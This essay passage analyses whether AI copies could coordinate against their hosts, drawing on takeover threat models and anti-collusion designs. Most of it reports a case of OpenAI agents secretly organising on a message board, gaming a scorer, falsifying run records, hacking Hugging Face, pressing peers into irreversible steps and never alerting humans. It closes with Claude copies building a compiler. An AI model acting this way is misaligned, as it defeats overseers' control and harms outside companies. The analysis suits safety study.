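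Real populations would be smaller. A working copy usually reads instructions, files and messages from other copies, which together are far longer than what it writes. If it reads ten tokens for every one it writes, and each token takes the same compute, the total falls to about 310,000 copy-years, although computers can store and reuse some of the work of reading. Chips also run less efficiently when generating text token by token than when training a model. Every running copy needs memory for its context. If each token needs a third of a megabyte, 100,000 tokens of context fill about 33 gigabytes, a sizeable share of the memory on one AI chip.

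Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. Even if each agent wrote a million tokens a day for a year, they would use less than 1 percent of the 3.4 million copy-years. The figure covers one platform at one company, so it is not a count of all the copies in the world. But it is a number that a company has chosen to run at once, and it is less than a third of the SA's strength in early 1931.

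The agents on that platform also run because Anthropic wants them to. A training budget belongs to a developer who has other uses for the hardware, and a challenger cannot count those computers in its power base until it can keep them switched on. Karnofsky conceded that humans could unplug the servers, but expected a large population of AI systems to find a way around that. They might fake normal work on a company's own machines, or use deception, blackmail or sincere promises to win human allies who would rent property and servers for them.

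Copies that rely on human allies would not have to recruit one another, but they would still have to recruit people, any of whom could go to the police. Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay also considers a world in which humans allow only a few AI systems to run. There, a single system hacks into enough servers to run a few copies and again looks for a few human allies. Such a group might need only a handful of helpers, far fewer than a mass movement needs, but they would hold positions that no copy could fill.

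### Whether copies keep the original's goal

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that digital error correction could preserve a stored mind's values with very little risk of corruption. Shulman argued that every copy of a saved emulation starts with the original's motives, and that the owner can check the loyalty of some copies with psychological tests and staged situations, or by inspecting their software directly, before making millions more. A movement can't test a human recruit this way and then enlist an exact copy of him as he was before the tests.

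However, error correction protects a copy's weights but not its context, and the copy's behavior depends on both. The two copies that haggled over a bicycle in Anthropic's office market had identical weights but took opposite sides.

Shulman foresaw that copies might change their values as their experiences differed. He proposed that they consent to deletion after a limited time, so that a fresh copy of the saved state could replace each one before its values drifted far. This would work for guards and clerks who do the same short task every day. It works less well for anyone who has to learn on the job, because deleting a copy also deletes what it has learned. For longer tasks, Shulman would have the owner save a new state once the copy had acquired the information it needed, but that state would also preserve any change in values that occurred during the learning. Short-lived copies would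 need written records for the continuity that Lenin expected from a stable group of leaders, and anyone who could alter those records could change how the copies behaved.

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the idea of inherited loyalty to human leaders. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. The paper argues that AI systems able to do these people's jobs would remove this check in several ways. A head of state or the head of an AI company could openly deploy a workforce built to obey him alone. Someone inside a developer could secretly train a model to serve him while it appeared to serve everyone, and if the model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and set huge numbers of copies to work on planning,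 hacking and weapons.

In each case, a plotter controls the AI's training or access to it instead of recruiting followers. He has to train a secret loyalty into the AI only once, whereas the SA had to win over each stormtrooper. But an auditor who discovers the loyalty in one copy has discovered it in all of them. The plotter would also have few people to help him control the AI if the training went wrong.

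### Goals about the world and goals about oneself

Even a perfectly copied goal may not give the copies a common purpose. Training might leave a model with the goal that a certain party should govern the country. Every copy would then want the same outcome, regardless of which copy brings it about. But training might instead leave the model with the goal "my run should succeed". The word "my" refers to a different run in each copy, so the copies would want different outcomes.

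Whether copies share a goal or each want their own success matters once something is scarce. Suppose ten copies are running and the host announces that it will keep only one. Copies that want the party to govern would choose whichever of them was best placed to help, and the others would stop. Copies that each want their own run to succeed would be rivals because they all want the same place, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its progress, hide useful findings and report the others' mistakes.

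Shulman's superorganisms depend on this distinction. He illustrated it with a war between two powers, one populated by a superorganism and the other by self-concerned individuals. Either side can destroy the other by striking first, but the retaliation will kill 90 percent of the attackers. If the self-concerned individuals struck first, each would face a 90 percent chance of death. The superorganism could use the spoils of war to build new hardware and quickly replace its losses, and would regard those deaths as no worse than its everyday deletions.

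People who became emulations might not agree on which kind of goal they had. Shulman cited a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Someone who thinks survival consists in psychological similarity may treat deletion as no worse than forgetting last night. Others might fear deletion but accept it anyway, like a soldier willing to die for her country.

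Shulman also described how selfish goals could become shared ones. Suppose A cares only about her own future selves and is about to split into B and C. She cares equally about both, so she would like them to care equally about each other, which gives her a reason to change their values before the split. Otherwise, B will care about B's descendants and C about C's, and the family will have competing branches after one generation. A therefore has to foresee the problem and be able to alter her successors' motives, and a model that users start and stop as they please has no opportunity to do this.

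It is unclear which kind of goal current training produces. Developers often train a model by scoring its individual runs and strengthening whatever led to a high score. The model could learn a tendency to get the task done or to make its own run score well. These tendencies look the same when only one copy is working, so developers could not tell from training on single runs which one the model had learned.

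Copies that share a goal about the world can still get in each other's way. Two copies with the same information may pick the same job and leave another undone, because they reason identically. Sending a message or numbering the copies solves this problem. Copies with different information may disagree about methods, as Hitler and Stennes did when both wanted the Nazis in power. This can be harder to resolve, since each copy may sincerely believe that the other is ruining the plan.

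### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

Some theorists think exact copies would cooperate even if each cared only about itself. The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Suppose a host suspects two copies, A and B, of hiding something and questions them separately. Each can stay silent or report the other, and each cares only about how many more days its own run will last. They will never deal with each other again, so neither can punish a betrayal. In the table, A's days come first and B's second.

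| | B stays silent | B reports A |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 20, 20 | 0, 30 |
| **A reports B** | 30, 0 | 10, 10 |

Causal decision theory recommends the act that would cause the best results. A's answer has no effect on B. If B stays silent, A gets 30 days by reporting and 20 by staying silent. If B reports, A gets 10 days by reporting and none by staying silent. Reporting is ten days better either way, so A reports. B reasons the same way, so each gets 10 days when both could have had 20 by staying silent.

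Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the results. Since B is an exact copy in the same position, A can expect B to do whatever A does. If A stays silent, B almost certainly does too, and A can expect 20 days. If A reports, it can expect 10, so it stays silent. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, gives the same answer. It treats A and B as two runs of one procedure and selects the best output for that procedure. The only possible outcomes are that both stay silent or both report, and the first is better.

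Defenders of causal decision theory reply that A's silence would be good news about B's choice but would not affect it, and that whatever B does, A gives up ten days by keeping quiet. Their critics point out that copies who reason causally predictably end up with half as many days. Causal theorists can accept this and say that the game rewards irrational players. Philosophers have not settled the dispute, and an AI system need not follow any of these theories consistently.

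The case for silence also weakens as the copies diverge. Let *q* be the probability that B makes the same choice as A. On the evidential view, A can expect 20*q* days if it stays silent and 10*q* + 30(1 − *q*) = 30 − 20*q* days if it reports, so silence is better only if *q* is above 0.75. A host can raise that threshold by rewarding informers more. If a copy that reports alone gets 100 days instead of 30, silence is better only if *q* is above about 0.91. Two copies with the same weights but different tasks and histories may well make the same choice less often than that.

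The copies need none of this if they share a goal about the world. Suppose A and B both want as many total days of running time as possible, whichever of them gets it. Two silent copies get 40 days between them, one silent copy and one informer get 30, and two informers get 20. Silence adds ten days to the total whatever the other copy does, so causal decision theory also recommends it. The argument for a copy clan's unity therefore depends mostly on what kind of goal the copies have, and the disputed decision theories matter mainly when that goal is about themselves.

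### Drexler's objection

Karnofsky did not try to show that AI systems would cooperate. His essay asks readers to suppose that humans "for some weird reason" keep building systems that coordinate against them, and says only that they would have many ways to do so, such as opening email accounts. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questioned that supposition. He was writing about highly capable question-answering systems and whether humans could use several of them to check each other's answers. A common objection was that the systems would collude to deceive their users, and Drexler answered that such collusion is fragile and that designers can easily disrupt it. He listed conditions that favour each outcome:

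| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of systems** | Few | Many |
| **Effect of a defector** | Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins it |
| **The systems** | Similar histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives |
| **Decisions** | Repeated, and visible to all | Made once, and mostly hidden |
| **Shared knowledge** | All know the circumstances | Many do not |

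A large population of copies meets some conditions from each column. The copies are as similar as any systems could be, but there are very many of them, and a secret plan fails if even one reveals it. If each of 1,000 copies had an independent 0.1 percent chance of reporting the plan, the chance that none did would be about 37 percent. With 10,000 copies, it would be less than one in 20,000. But the chances are not independent when the copies share weights. In similar contexts, nearly all of them may keep the secret or nearly all may reveal it, so adding more copies protects the host less than it would if each acted independently.

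Drexler's remedy was to avoid such populations. He recommended that designers use varied systems to propose answers and varied critics to examine them, since any one critic could expose a deception. He also wanted designers to restart each system from a fixed state, without memories of earlier problems, and to give it only the information its task required. Shulman proposed almost the same procedure for keeping copies loyal. A leader who controls the saved state can use resets to stop his copies from drifting away from him, and a host can also use them to stop copies from building up a conspiracy.

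Shulman, too, thought that separate lineages could keep each other honest. He imagined two governments that distrust each other, each staffed by its own superorganism, enforcing a treaty through joint teams of inspectors. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, to keep them from communicating in code, and each could raise the alarm if another broke the rules.

One reply to Drexler is that sufficiently intelligent systems could collude without exchanging messages, because each would infer that others like it existed and would use a decision theory that led them all to collude. Drexler answered in a footnote that such systems would also infer the existence of systems unlike them, including critics with opposed objectives, and would see that deception was risky. This answer is persuasive only if such critics exist. If every system were a copy of one model, each would be right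 to infer that the others were like it, and that inference would favour collusion.

Other critics say that AI has not developed as Drexler expected. He pictured many specialised services, but companies have put much of their effort into a few large general models. Some add that splitting a system into services would either leave every part too limited for hard problems or make one part capable enough to be dangerous by itself. This second criticism doesn't apply to Drexler's case against collusion, which already assumes superhuman ability. The first is more damaging, because a company that uses one model both to do its work and to check it lacks the diversity that his argument requires.

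Agents have also cooperated without permission in practice, most strikingly at OpenAI in July 2026. This doesn't contradict Drexler, who claimed only that hosts can prevent collusion if they design their systems to do so. That means paying for different models, withholding information that might make each copy more useful, and rewarding copies that inform on the others.

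## The 1,200 OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026

In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI, nearly all of them copies of one model, found a way to message each other, which the company had never intended. Without being told to form a group, they divided up work, made rules for shared projects and pressed one another to take risks. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

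Most of what outsiders know about the group comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Karnofsky adapted Cotra's forecasts for his estimate of 300 million copies. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote before acting.

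### A test that many agents could not pass

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking puzzles. It contains 898 puzzles, according to Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, an essay that objects to headlines about "rogue AI". Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to exploit it to obtain a hidden string of characters, called the flag. Each agent also had a budget that limited how much work it could do, and some budgets were large enough for several days. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone.

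ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30 to 40 percent of the programs, the specified flaw cannot be used to reach the flag. They did not intend this, but it is often hard to tell in advance which flaws an attacker can use. An agent given such a program could not pass honestly. Many of these agents looked for ways to cheat, and while looking they noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages.

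About 95 percent of the agents in the later attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model". The other 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. When OpenAI searched for agents that had used the message board, 122 of the 1,196 transcripts it found, or about 10 percent, were Sol's. Wijk and colleagues do not say how many copies of each model OpenAI launched, so these figures can't show whether Sol's copies were less likely to join in.

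### How the board began

One agent, which later named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, worked on its program for hours and concluded that the task was impossible. Late on 8 July it left a request for ideas in the shared package store, where other agents could see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. Other agents had started a separate board about five hours earlier, but PHASEONE10841 did not know about it, and it never became as popular. It seems that copies with the same training, tools and problem were likely to have the same idea.

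Agents that found the board wrote things like "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". The writer Venkatesh Rao warns that such language shows only that the system describes the discovery in an excited person's words, not that it is excited. The same caution applies where agents wrote about honour, sacrifice or their "peers". Their reasoning is better evidence when it matches what they did next.

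Within an hour of the founder's first message, one agent suggested a way to work out the flag for any ExploitGym task, and another later confirmed that it was right. Every agent could now have passed by submitting its flag. But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained their flags. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag through the shortcut, because they expected the scorer to find this in the agent's transcript and fail it. The group spent most of its short existence trying to get round this check, which OpenAI's scorer did not make.

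The agents' mistaken belief may have been a correlated failure, meaning a fault that appears in all copies at once because they share the same weights. However, the agents had a sensible reason for the belief, and different models that read the same paper might have made the same mistake. Agents already on the board also helped spread it by telling newcomers about the strict scorer.

### Dividing up the work

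About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. It asked for notes, and the founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent called itself PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted the last part of the name) and soon became the main coordinator. It wrote that the agents could form a "broad coalition" but had "too many duplicate efforts". By early afternoon on 9 July it had sent 31 assignments.

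The agents seem to have been organised more loosely than the "sprawling hierarchy" under a "new boss" described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Wijk and colleagues estimate that the coordinator sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from about 20 percent on 9 July to about 5 percent by 11 July, as other coordinators became more active.

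The coordinator's influence extended beyond the agents it messaged, because agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to one of its assignments. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about one in six to nearly half.

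Agents called the separate strands of work "lanes", and many shared projects had an "owner". An agent could post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or VETO to block a proposal. These rules worked well in one case, when a shared file disappeared while its owner, an agent its team called B, was not answering. Its teammate D had a copy but hesitated to use it, because the team had agreed that only one member should write to that location. D looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown and, when nobody objected, put its copy in place. B later returned and thanked D for taking over.

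Most of the agents' messages did not give orders. Wijk and colleagues sorted about 70,000 messages from 7 to 13 July, mainly by their opening words. About 53 percent shared information or ideas, and 27 percent asked questions or made requests. Only about 5 percent dealt with holds, vetoes, assignments and plans, although an order phrased as a request may have been counted in another group.

The agents changed how they communicated as the board grew. On the evening of 9 July, one agent found the main list of messages too long and created a mailbox for messages addressed to it, but nobody used the mailbox. About five hours later another agent, apparently independently, had the same idea and asked others to reply in its mailbox. The practice began to spread later that day, when an agent looked into another agent's mailbox and made its own. The copies had the same weights, but each had to read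 about a new practice or invent it again.

### What the group achieved

The board allowed an agent's findings to outlast its run. An agent normally stopped once it had submitted its answer, so it could not study the scorer at work and then use what it had learned. Agent 49903 proposed that agents about to finish leave something behind to send information to the board when the scorer arrived. Early attempts on 9 July mostly showed only that this was possible. The coordinator later revived the project, appointed owners and told them to recruit agents near the end of their budgets. After many failures on 10 July, an agent helped by about a dozen others sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

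Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability, working alone, would probably not have reached several of the group's milestones. The agents built easier versions of many of the programs they had to attack, and they shared tools for reaching the internet. They also tested ways to falsify the records of their own runs, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contain small-scale examples of this.

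On 11 July most of the group turned to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find clues about the scorer. They broke into the company's systems and gained access to private database records and repositories. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90 percent quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly.

By 13 July the group had still not achieved its main purpose, which was to find a general way to cheat the scorer. It never managed to replace the real programs with its easier ones, and the search at Hugging Face did not solve the problem. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. An agent that had simply submitted the shortcut flag on the first night would have passed. Many that stayed to work on the group's projects probably stopped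 running before submitting anything. The group had plenty of labour, which it used without the host's consent, but it wasted much of it because its members shared a mistaken belief about the scorer.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them. The coordinator often assigned a long-running agent as a recruiter, to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. The simplest form of the copy-clan argument implies that copies wouldn't need recruiters. These copies did need persuading, although only a few messages seem to have been enough in the cases Wijk and colleagues describe.

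Wijk and colleagues followed a reluctant agent called KAM1196A. It had promised to disable the program it was supposed to attack, to test whether one of the group's easier versions would replace it. If the test failed, the agent would have no way to recover the original program and would almost certainly fail its task. It reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Later it tried to delay the experiment by two hours.

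Another agent pressed KAM1196A to go ahead with the experiment. It pointed out that KAM1196A had already seen its flag and so had no score to lose, claimed that the result would save "hundreds" of others, and asked it to "please honor commit". KAM1196A then wrote that the step was irreversible and that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget. In favour of going ahead, it cited "continuity and fairness", the value of the result to many agents and the low value of its own run. It concluded, "We'll honor." Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it carried out the experiment.

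At least one volunteer seems to have ended its own run. On 9 July an agent urged another, numbered 53927, to try to make its own system restart, which might reveal how to reset the program it was attacking. Agent 53927 announced the test, promised to report back and posted nothing more. Its transcript ends right after the test. Over the next ten minutes other agents grew more certain that it was not coming back, and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

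Agents with more to lose made different choices. One still had a very large budget when others asked it to end its run for an experiment. It worried that this "forfeits our chance", but it had already seen its flag, and it eventually agreed because its prospects were "maybe already near zero". Agent 49903, which had proposed leaving something behind for the scorer, backed out of its own experiment. It estimated that the attempt might carry a risk of more than 20 percent and would help in less than 5 percent of cases, and it deleted its work minutes before submitting.

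The agents that were ready to make sacrifices tended to believe they had little left to sacrifice. There were exceptions, such as an agent that noted that information about the scorer was "not useful to us, but shared pool", and set up the experiment anyway. Wijk and colleagues chose these cases because they were striking, so the cases cannot show how common either attitude was.

### Loyalty or a shared problem

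Wijk and colleagues also looked at why agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They took 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and had AI agents label every reason that appeared in the transcripts. Most of the 100 gave several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
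| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever they might find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main reason seemed to be to understand the scorer or get hold of its code, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully.

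These figures suggest that a shared problem brought most of the agents together. They all faced the same scorer, and a general cheat would have helped them all. Only a quarter mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, so the coordinators' authority does not explain the rush to join.

A shared problem does not fully explain the cooperation, however. Any agent on the board could use a general cheat that another agent had found, so a purely self-interested agent would have left the risky work to others and waited. Wijk and colleagues found no free-riding of this kind. Agents preferred work that helped their own tasks, but most freely shared what they found, and very few asked for anything in return. The figure of 21 may also understate how far they acted for the group, because an agent that wanted to understand the scorer for everybody's benefit could have received only the first label.

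Observers disagreed about whether the volunteers had sacrificed anything or had simply realised that they would fail anyway. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who retold the incident for a general audience, thinks some clearly believed they were making a sacrifice, and he quotes KAM1196A's reasoning as an example. That agent was reluctant to give up its remaining budget, but it also wrote that its run was worth less because it had seen the flag. It is harder to dismiss Patel's other point, that agents that thought they would fail still chose to help the group when they could have alerted a human.

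Many agents behaved as though they wanted other copies' runs to succeed as well as their own, which is the kind of goal a copy clan needs. But this is weak evidence of loyalty, because volunteering meant failing a test that most of the volunteers already expected to fail. Nobody offered an agent a better score or a longer run for informing on the others, so OpenAI never tested the group's cohesion the way Drexler proposed, by rewarding informers.

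### Refusals and silence

The agents knew that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote that breaking into outside systems was not part of its task, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found many such remarks, but ethical doubts rarely changed what an agent did.

One agent reportedly refused to take part at all. It concluded that another agent was probably behind some suspicious uploads to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity and decided to stay away from it. Another agent realised that it could restart or delete some of the company's running machines and chose not to for ethical reasons, but it kept exploring with login details it had no right to use.

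An agent also stopped the group from contacting an outsider. Another agent had found a way to send email and thought of politely asking a researcher for access to the researcher's restricted dataset. It was unsure whether this was acceptable, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. An agent called 38148C vetoed the plan because it would manipulate a real person, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. Yet an agent with the same name had found the first working Hugging Face login details and helped to start the attack. It apparently saw a difference between breaking into a company's computers and deceiving one of the company's users.

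This was one of the few times the group considered reaching people outside it. A few agents got into restricted datasets by requesting access, but other requests went unanswered. The incident is weak evidence about how well such a group could reach the public, because the agents hardly needed the public for what they were trying to do.

No agent told a human what was going on. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered it. According to the AI agents that analysed these cases, some had decided that reporting was not their task and others had seen no easy way to do it. One noted that there was "No user" to tell. Some agents took their concerns to the board, as if it were the proper authority. One of them used the board to call for urgent containment after it saw a private key in some logs.

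The 1,200 agents did not decide independently, since nearly all of them shared one set of weights and many were reading the same messages. Their silence is good evidence about one model in one situation but much weaker evidence about copies in general. A host that gave each agent an obvious way to report trouble might have got a different result, and providing one would take very little effort.

### Broken rules and false identities

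The group's rules often failed. One agent complained that many others were ignoring a hold, but decided to keep to it anyway. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its hold, and that the wrong job was about to run. It could not tell whether this was careless or hostile, and hurried to restore its own version and post a veto.

Agents could veto a proposal only if they had time to read it. One agent formally followed the veto rule by announcing a risky step and saying it would go ahead unless somebody objected. But it allowed only about 40 seconds, which made the rule useless. Nobody answered in that time, so it proceeded.

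Mistakes also spread through the board. The agents' systems sometimes restarted without warning, and one agent thought it could predict the next restarts. It persuaded others to hurry their plans, but the restarts did not come when it expected. Other agents caught some errors, including an earlier and equally unfounded prediction.

On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted a message as another agent and triggered an action by mistake. A different agent pointed out that "names can be posted by anyone" and that there might be an impostor. Some agents then began signing important messages with cryptographic keys, which let others check who wrote a message. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys and together posted 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

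Before the agents' messages were signed, anyone who could write to the board could have issued orders in the coordinator's name. A signature proved that a message came from the same sender as earlier ones with that key, but not that the sender was a loyal member of the group when it first appeared. A host could therefore still have introduced its own agent with a valid key, much as the Russian police planted spies in Lenin's study circles. There is no sign that OpenAI tried to impersonate the coordinator or plant an agent.

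### The stop on 12 July

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues used an AI agent to identify the attack's eleven most important coordinators, all of which had stopped by early that day. The transcripts show no sign that the agents expected to run out of budget together, so Wijk and colleagues think something outside the group probably ended their runs, but they do not know what. Patel suggests a random crash, or a researcher who wanted the computers for something else.

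Activity on the board fell sharply. Many ordinary members disappeared along with the coordinators, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from losing leaders and how much from losing labour. By 13 July, when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, another agent had become an important coordinator and the group had returned to attacking OpenAI's package store. The group could therefore replace a coordinator, at least while enough agents were still running.

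The board outlasted most of the agents that used it. Wijk and colleagues report that a later set of agents found the board after 13 July and adopted the practice of signing messages. Patel writes, drawing on OpenAI's report, that this later group ran on a newer and more capable model and had gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI by 19 July. An OpenAI researcher replied that this cluster was separate from the computers with access to the models' weights. Nobody outside OpenAI has investigated that episode in detail.

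Written records gave the group some of the continuity that Lenin expected from a stable core of leaders, but OpenAI, as the host, could easily destroy them. Agents had used an earlier message board in the same package store before July, and OpenAI erased it on 6 July when it replaced the store after a security problem. According to Patel, the staff who responded did not realise that agents had been using the store to communicate.

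### What the investigators could not see

OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators also could not run the internal model themselves to see how it behaved under different conditions.

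Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They found that the copies made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second copy to review the case, it said the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because the board had approved it. Sol had also taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it was lying to them but could not rule it out.

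Nearly all the messages on the main board could be traced to agents in the data, but the data covered only agents that had found the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6 percent of them, and the share would be smaller if it launched more. Some of the others may have had tasks they could solve, or may never have looked in the right place. The 90 percent who joined the attack were a share only of agents that had already looked for a way to cheat or had stumbled on others who had, so the figure is a poor guide to how many copies would answer a call to join such a group.

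OpenAI may also have taught the agents to work together. One of its researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. A reader's comment on an essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes OpenAI's report as saying that the company trained the internal model "to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration". Patel adds that agents began leaving each other messages in the package store in May, while the model was still in training. If the messages helped them score well, training would have strengthened the habit without anyone planning it.

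### Halfway to a takeover?

In a personal post, Cotra described the incident in much more alarming terms than she and her colleagues had in their joint report. Patel quotes her as writing that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Earlier cases had mostly involved single agents that altered a test or looked up an answer. She expected that within another six months, agents could keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. Such a group might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until it controlled the development of later systems.

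In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport objected to this way of thinking. He described an agent as a fairly simple program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and then carries it out. He argued that the model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that any plots it describes may echo science fiction in its training data. He also thought a long chain of such steps would tend to garble the goal people had given the system, as in a game of telephone.

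At first Newport also explained the "swarm" as a common technique in which one agent hands parts of its task to others. On 1 September, after looking more closely at the METR findings, he added a correction saying that OpenAI had been running many hundreds of independent agents. He noted that if the model had been tuned towards cooperation, the messages between them were perhaps to be expected.

His doubts about the written reasoning weaken any claim about what the agents wanted, including the table of reasons for joining. They matter much less for the evidence that the agents organised, because the messages, assignments and break-ins happened whatever caused them. His comparison with a game of telephone also does not fit the record very well. The agents did far more than anybody had asked, but they pursued a consistent aim for days and chose sensible steps towards it, given what they believed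 about the scorer.

If training explains the cooperation, the incident is less surprising, and other models might not behave the same way. But that does little to reduce the risk from human plotters, because a leader who wanted copies to replace his cadres would train them to work together. On this explanation, OpenAI's agents kept cooperating as they had been trained to, even though the company had meant them to work alone.

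Cotra's "more than 50%" is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring progress toward a takeover. The agents were working toward a passing score, and Wijk and colleagues found that they often tried to get past automatic checks but rarely tried to hide from people. Cotra replies that agents could easily have concealed more if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. Because these agents hardly tried to hide from people, their failure to cover their tracks does not show how well a group that did try would manage.

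## Parallel Claude instances writing a compiler: copies as a workforce

The OpenAI agents in July 2026 spent much of their labour on a scorer that did not work as they assumed. Copies can waste far less labour when they have a task they can do and tests that show whether they have done it. In February 2026 Anthropic published an account of how 16 copies of Claude wrote a compiler in two weeks. That May an engineer used up to 64 copies to translate a larger program into another programming language in 11 days. Anthropic employees wrote the accounts of both projects, which used their own company's models, but outsiders can inspect the code.

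### Sixteen copies and one compiler

A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions that a computer can run. Nicholas Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), describes how he set copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write one for the C language from scratch. Each copy worked in an isolated environment without internet access. A short program gave it the standing instructions and, whenever it finished, started a new session with an empty context. (One copy accidentally killed this program and so ended its own run.)

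The team used nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. Its compiler, about 100,000 lines long, can build a working version of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor and passes 99 percent of the tests in most standard compiler test suites. But the programs it produces are less efficient than those from GCC, a long-established free compiler, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. It also still has to call GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Towards the end, new features kept breaking old ones, and Carlini concluded that the team had nearly reached the limit of the model's ability.

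The copies wrote 140 million tokens, or about 625,000 a day each. That is below the million a day used in the earlier estimate of how many copies a training budget buys. They read about 14 tokens for every one they wrote.

Carlini gave the copies no leader and no means of sending each other messages. They shared only a store of code, which they managed with git, a tool that programmers use to combine their changes. To claim a task, a copy wrote a text file named after the task in a shared folder. If two copies claimed the same task, git forced the second to pick another. The copy then did the work, merged in the others' changes, uploaded its own and deleted the claim file. Changes often conflicted, but the copies could usually resolve the conflicts themselves. Since each new session began with no memory of the last, Carlini told the copies to keep detailed notes on their progress.

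### When every copy found the same bug

This arrangement worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each copy could choose a different one. Once nearly all the tests passed, each copy took a different open-source program and tried to get it to compile.

The copies got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. This was one giant task, so every copy ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the other copies' fixes, which made sixteen copies no more useful than one. The claim files did little to help, because they only kept copies apart when there was more than one task to claim.

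Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. He wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and only the remainder with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the remainder. If it failed, the test could narrow the search by compiling some of those files with GCC too. Because the files were chosen at random, the copies could now work on different bugs at the same time. If, for example, five files out of 1,000 each expose a different bug, a copy that tries the new compiler on 200 random files will hit one of the five on average, and a copy with another 200 will often hit a different one. Some files failed only in combination with others, and finding those pairs required another technique.

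Carlini did not run a mixed team for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the duplication came from the copies being identical. Sixteen human programmers would also have hit the same bug first. But Carlini reports that a copy left to itself usually picked the "next most obvious" problem, and copies with the same weights and the same files probably tend to agree on which problem that is.

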